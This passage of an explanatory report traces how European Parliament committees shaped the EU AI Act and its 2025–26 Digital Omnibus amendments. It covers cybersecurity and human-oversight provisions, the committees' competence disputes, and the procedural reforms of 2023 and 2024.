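| Errors and faults | System must be resilient | System must be "as resilient as possible", through technical and organisational measures | Same as ITRE | Close to ITRE |
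| Attacks specific to AI | Manipulated training data, deceptive inputs and model flaws | Adds tampering with pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality | Same as ITRE | Close to ITRE |

ITRE's most durable changes concerned cybersecurity. The Commission's text already covered "data poisoning", in which an attacker manipulates the data used to train a system. ITRE added "model poisoning", in which the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that a developer builds into the system. A company could check all of its own training data and still introduce a vulnerability through a model obtained elsewhere. ITRE also added attacks on confidentiality, which can include attempts to extract private training data. Its text required providers, where appropriate, to detect, respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them. All of these additions are in the final Act.

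ITRE's change on errors and faults also survived, but it made the requirement more lenient. The Commission had required systems to be resilient, and ITRE changed this to "as resilient as possible". The new wording allows for the fact that no system can handle every fault, but it also gives a provider more room to argue that it has done enough.

The benchmarking proposal became weaker at almost every stage. Maydell had wanted a European authority, ITRE settled for coordination and non-binding guidance, and the final Act only requires the Commission to encourage the development of suitable methods "as appropriate". The Act does mention cooperation with metrology (the science of measurement) and benchmarking authorities, so part of the original idea remains.

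ITRE had a similar record on Article 55. The final version, Article 62, keeps priority access to sandboxes for SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU, and help for them to take part in standard-setting. It bases reductions in conformity assessment fees on firms' size, market size and other relevant indicators, but leaves out their stage of development and market demand, which ITRE had named.

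### Article 14 from proposal to law

The Commission's version of Article 14 required that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it was in use and stop it if necessary. JURI made the amount of oversight depend on the risk. It required overseers to have AI literacy, support and authority, and specified that a stop button should halt the system in a safe state. A surgical robot, for instance, might cause more harm by freezing mid-operation. JURI also allowed an exception where human interference would increase the risk or make the system perform worse.

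Parliament adopted nearly all of JURI's wording in 2023. The final Act keeps the wording on halting systems in a safe state and makes oversight depend on a system's risks, autonomy and context. It drops JURI's reference to environmental risks and the exception to the stop button. Most of the requirements for overseers moved to Article 26, which covers the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems.

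JURI also strengthened a rule for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. The Commission had proposed that at least two people confirm a match before anyone acted on it. JURI added that these people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and this wording is in the final Act. But the Act also includes an exception, which the Council wanted, for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. JURI's addition therefore has no effect in some of the situations where a mistaken match could be most serious.

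JURI's opinion changed the introduction to the list of overseers' abilities so that providers would have to supply systems in a way that made oversight possible. The final article resembles this change, but the Council's position of December 2022 contained almost the same wording, so it is impossible to tell from the final text whether the provision came from JURI or the Council.

### The effect of exclusive competence

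Exclusive competence probably explains why Parliament's position followed the opinions so closely on these articles. For example, the Commission had written that high-risk systems "shall" be designed to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. ITRE changed this to "should achieve", which in EU legislation normally expresses a recommendation, and Parliament adopted the change. The lead committees, IMCO and LIBE, would probably have corrected this awkward drafting if they had felt free to edit the article.

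ITRE heavily amended Article 10, on training data, but did not control it, so IMCO and LIBE could be more selective than they were with Article 15. Parliament accepted some of ITRE's additions, including transparency about why data had originally been collected. But it rejected a proposal that providers need only make their "best possible efforts" to ensure that datasets were relevant and representative, and it left out a clause that would have let providers rely on third parties' assurances about data quality.

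IMCO and LIBE might have accepted most of ITRE's changes to Article 15 even if ITRE had not had exclusive competence, because S&D and Renew, the groups of the two lead rapporteurs, had supported ITRE's opinion in committee. The addition of new types of cyberattack, in particular, was unlikely to provoke much opposition.

The effect on the final law is harder to establish, because Parliament's negotiators could still concede the two committees' wording in the trilogues, which ran from June to December 2023. It is unclear how much influence Maydell or Voss had over the concessions on their articles. Benifei, one of the lead rapporteurs, reported back to IMCO on the talks in January 2024, according to the European Parliament's minutes (2024).

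The negotiators' draft of 21 January, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024), labels provisions by the institution they came from. These labels can show that wording came from Parliament, but not which committee wrote it or why the negotiators kept it.

The additions on model poisoning and confidentiality attacks are the strongest evidence of ITRE's influence on the final Act. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position included them, so they must have entered the negotiations through Parliament, which had taken them from ITRE. ITRE's exclusive competence secured their place in Parliament's position. ITRE had also promoted the OECD-based definition of AI, which affects the scope of the whole law, but it had no exclusive competence over that definition.

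## New rules and a second dispute over the AI Act, 2022 to 2026

On 30 June 2022, sixteen days after ITRE adopted its opinion on the AI Act, the Conference of Presidents confirmed ITRE as lead committee on the Chips Act, a law to strengthen semiconductor production in the EU. JURI and IMCO, which were also in the AI Act dispute, had disagreed with ITRE over the bill in the Conference of Committee Chairs, according to Agence Europe's *‘Chips Act’, European Parliament Conference of Presidents confirms Industry and Research Committee*.

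The results probably differed because the bills covered different subjects. The Chips Act supported research and new factories, areas clearly within ITRE's remit, while the AI Act was mainly market regulation. ITRE's failure to win the lead on the AI Act is therefore poor evidence that the committee was generally weak.

### Two changes to the rules

By October 2022, Parliament was considering new rules to prevent disputes of this kind. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) gave the AI Act as its first example of what should not happen again. It is less clear whether the reformers had the AI Act in mind. The European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2023), a summary of Gabriele Bischoff's report, gives shorter disputes and fewer delays as the reasons for the changes and does not mention the AI Act.

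Parliament adopted Bischoff's changes on 13 June 2023 by 607 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions, according to a later European Parliament summary. The changes gave committees two weeks to raise a dispute instead of four. This period ran from the President's referral of the bill rather than the announcement in plenary, and excluded weeks without parliamentary activity. The committee chairs had to make a recommendation by their second meeting after that deadline. The group leaders then had six weeks from receiving the recommendation to make a decision, or it would take effect automatically.

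The new rules set a deadline for the chairs, which the 2021 rules had not done. Parliament also changed the procedure so that the President would announce a referral in plenary only after any dispute had ended.

A second reform replaced much of this procedure within a year. The constitutional affairs committee prepared it in a report by Salvatore De Meo, an Italian EPP member, and the plenary adopted it on 10 April 2024. The new rules took effect on 16 July, at the start of the next parliamentary term. Their text is in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform ‘Parliament 2024’* (2024).

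Since then, the President has been able to refer a bill directly to two or three joint lead committees and name the committees that will give opinions at the same time. Any committee or political group that disagrees with the choice of lead has two weeks to object. It must give detailed reasons in writing and propose an alternative based on the committees' official remits. If nobody objects in time, the President's choice is final.

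After an objection, the group leaders may ask the committee chairs for a recommendation but no longer have to. If asked, the chairs must adopt one at their next meeting. The leaders must decide at their own next meeting, provided they have had the recommendation for at least a week. If the President was unsure and consulted the chairs before referring the bill, only political groups may object afterwards.

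Giving groups the right to object brought the rules closer to how Parliament already worked, since the group leaders had overturned the chairs' recommendation on the AI Act. But under the 2024 reform, the six-week limit, after which a recommendation takes effect automatically, now applies only to reports that do not concern bills. The new rule therefore has no fallback if the leaders fail to decide on a bill at the required meeting.

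The reform also introduced temporary legislative committees, which the Conference of Presidents can ask Parliament to set up. Agence Europe's *MEPs suggest setting up temporary committees to settle internal conflicts of competence* reported that the constitutional affairs committee intended them as a last resort for disputes involving more than three committees. The AI Act would have been an obvious candidate, since five committees sought a formal role. A temporary committee would not necessarily have been quicker, because the political groups would still have had to agree on its members.

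### The end of associated committees

The 2024 reform abolished the status that ITRE and JURI had held on the AI Act. A committee can now share the lead or give an opinion, but there is no intermediate role. The reform also made a joint lead easier to justify. A bill now only has to fall within the remits of two or three committees, none of which has the predominant claim. It no longer has to be of major importance or belong "indissociably" to several committees.

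At the same time, Parliament made opinions much stronger, giving every opinion-giving committee some rights that even associated committees had lacked.

| Right | Ordinary opinion, 2021 | Associated committee, 2021 | Opinion since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put amendments in the lead committee's report without a vote | No | Yes, under exclusive competence | No |
| Take rejected amendments to the plenary | No | Yes, under shared competence | Yes |
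| Attend shadow rapporteurs' meetings | No guarantee | No guarantee | Yes, as an adviser |
| Request a plenary vote before talks with the Council begin | No | No | Yes |

In effect, the reform made the informal "56+" a general right. The opinion rapporteur must now be invited to the shadow rapporteurs' meetings and to meetings to prepare for negotiations with the Council, at least during the first reading. The rapporteurs must also keep each other informed and try to agree on their texts, as Rule 57 had required for associated committees. However, taking part is now harder, because a committee may give an opinion only if a substantial part of the bill falls within its remit. Any amendments outside that remit are inadmissible.

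ITRE would have lost some powers over the AI Act under these rules and gained others. IMCO and LIBE could have voted down its wording on cybersecurity and small firms, which they apparently had to accept in 2023. But if they had rejected other ITRE amendments within its remit, ITRE could have taken those to the plenary. Its rapporteur, Eva Maydell, would also have been entitled to attend the meetings that prepared for the trilogues, in which Parliament gave up much of ITRE's text. She would have attended only as an adviser, so this might not have changed the result.

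Abolishing the middle status could make disputes more or less likely. A committee that wants guaranteed control over any part of a bill now has to seek a joint lead, which gives it a reason to object. But a committee that loses the dispute keeps more rights than an ordinary opinion would have given it in 2021.

### The 2021 dispute under the newer deadlines

The time the newer rules would have saved on the AI Act depends on when the President would have referred it. In 2021 the time limit ran only from the announcement in plenary on 8 June. Under the newer rules, the President can refer a bill before it is available in every official language, so he could have referred the AI Act much sooner.

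The table shows estimates of when the leaders would have had to decide after a referral on 8 June or on 28 April, a week after the proposal. The estimates assume that the committee chairs met once a month except in August, and that the two weeks for objections included no exempt weeks. The estimates for the 2024 rules also assume that the leaders asked for a recommendation.

| Rules | Referral on 8 June 2021 | Referral on 28 April 2021 |
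|---|---|---|
| 2023 rules | Late October | Late July |
| 2024 rules | Mid-July or early September | June |

If the 2023 deadlines had applied from the same referral date, the dispute would have ended only about a month before the actual decision on 1 December, because the summer break would have delayed the chairs' second meeting until September. An earlier referral would have made more difference than the shorter deadlines.

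These estimates depend on Parliament keeping to its own deadlines, which it did not do in 2021.

### The group monitoring the AI Act

JURI sought a larger role again after the AI Act became law. In October 2024, it asked to join a working group that Parliament was creating to follow how the Commission and national authorities applied the Act. The original plan included only IMCO and LIBE, according to Kroet's Euronews article *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group*. The article's introduction mentions the "industry" committee, but the text shows that this means IMCO. ITRE does not appear to have been part of the plan.

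Such groups examine the Commission's secondary rules and question officials and companies, mostly in private, but they cannot amend laws. A seat would still have given JURI regular access to information about the AI Act, and perhaps a better claim to a role in later amendments.

It is unclear whether JURI got its seat, but the group went ahead and was due to report back to IMCO on 25 February 2026, according to a European Parliament agenda (2026). One of the group's co-chairs was Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, who by then was also working on the first major amendments to the AI Act.

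### The dispute of 2025

The Commission proposed those amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. Their main purpose was to postpone the rules on high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards that companies needed might not be ready in time.

Parliament initially planned to give each bill in the package to the committees that had worked on the original laws, according to *EU Parliament plans to use same committees on digital changes* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2025). IMCO and LIBE would again have led jointly on the AI Act. On 4 December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU parliamentary committees challenge process for AI law amendments* that two committees had objected. The timing fits the new two-week deadline.

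It is unclear which two committees these were. JURI is a reasonable guess for one of them, because it had challenged IMCO in 2021 and asked to join the monitoring group in 2024. Its coordinators met behind closed doors on 3 December, the day before the news broke, but the European Parliament minutes do not record what they decided. That day JURI also appointed the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky as rapporteur for an opinion. The appointment might mean that JURI had accepted a lesser role, but ITRE had made similar preparations in 2021 while still in dispute with IMCO.

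There is even less reason to think that ITRE was one of the two. Parliament's plan followed the original laws, so ITRE was in line to lead jointly with LIBE on the package's other main bill, on data and cybersecurity reporting. It later declined to give even an opinion on the AI bill. ITRE could have objected in December and lost interest when the objection failed, but nothing confirms this.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Committees’ dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament* that Parliament had settled the dispute and confirmed the original arrangement by 17 December. That was 28 days after the Commission's proposal, compared with 224 days in 2021. The President announced the referral in plenary on 19 January 2026.

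The new rules probably helped, but this case was also easier. Parliament could repeat the arrangement it had used for the original Act, whereas in 2021 it had to choose among several untested ones. It was also under more pressure to act quickly, because a seven-month dispute would have lasted until late June 2026, leaving only weeks to postpone rules due to apply on 2 August.

### Work on the Digital Omnibus on AI

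Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported in January that the EPP's Arba Kokalari, from Sweden, had become rapporteur for IMCO and McNamara rapporteur for LIBE. The same committees were in charge as on the original Act, but S&D, which had then held the IMCO post, now had to work through shadow rapporteurs. JURI had lost the lead, but Axel Voss, who had written its opinion in 2022, could still take part through LIBE, where he was among the members working with McNamara, according to Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*.

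ITRE decided on 28 January not to give an opinion, according to the European Parliament's joint report (2026), but it shared the lead on the data bill with LIBE, according to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. ITRE's reason for not giving an opinion is not on record, though it may have preferred to concentrate on a bill it could control.

By staying out, ITRE gave up a chance to comment on the AI Act's help for small firms. In 2022 it had pushed to extend such help to medium-sized firms. The Commission now wanted to extend some of it to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized firm, and IMCO and LIBE supported the extension.

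JURI adopted its opinion on 24 February by 18 votes to 6. One of its amendments would have moved the EU's machinery law to a different section of an annex to the AI Act, so that AI safety requirements for machinery would come mainly through the machinery law. The justification was that some requirements appeared in both laws. IMCO and LIBE took a similar approach to products more generally, supporting lighter AI Act obligations where other EU safety laws already applied. JURI may have influenced them, but Kokalari was also calling for such overlaps to be removed.

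The bill also reopened the issue of AI literacy, which JURI had helped put into the original Act. The Commission proposed to end companies' duty to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, and to have governments encourage training instead. IMCO and LIBE kept a weaker duty, under which companies would have to "support" AI literacy rather than ensure it.

IMCO and LIBE adopted their joint report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, the committees wanted the high-risk rules to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. They also added a ban on "nudifier" systems, which create sexual images of real people without their consent.

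The plenary approved this position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). The Council had adopted its own position on 13 March, and the two sides reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). IMCO and LIBE accepted the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light*, 2026).

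The final plenary vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to a European Parliament summary (2026). It came 209 days after the Commission's proposal. In 2021, Parliament took 224 days to choose the lead committees for the original Act.
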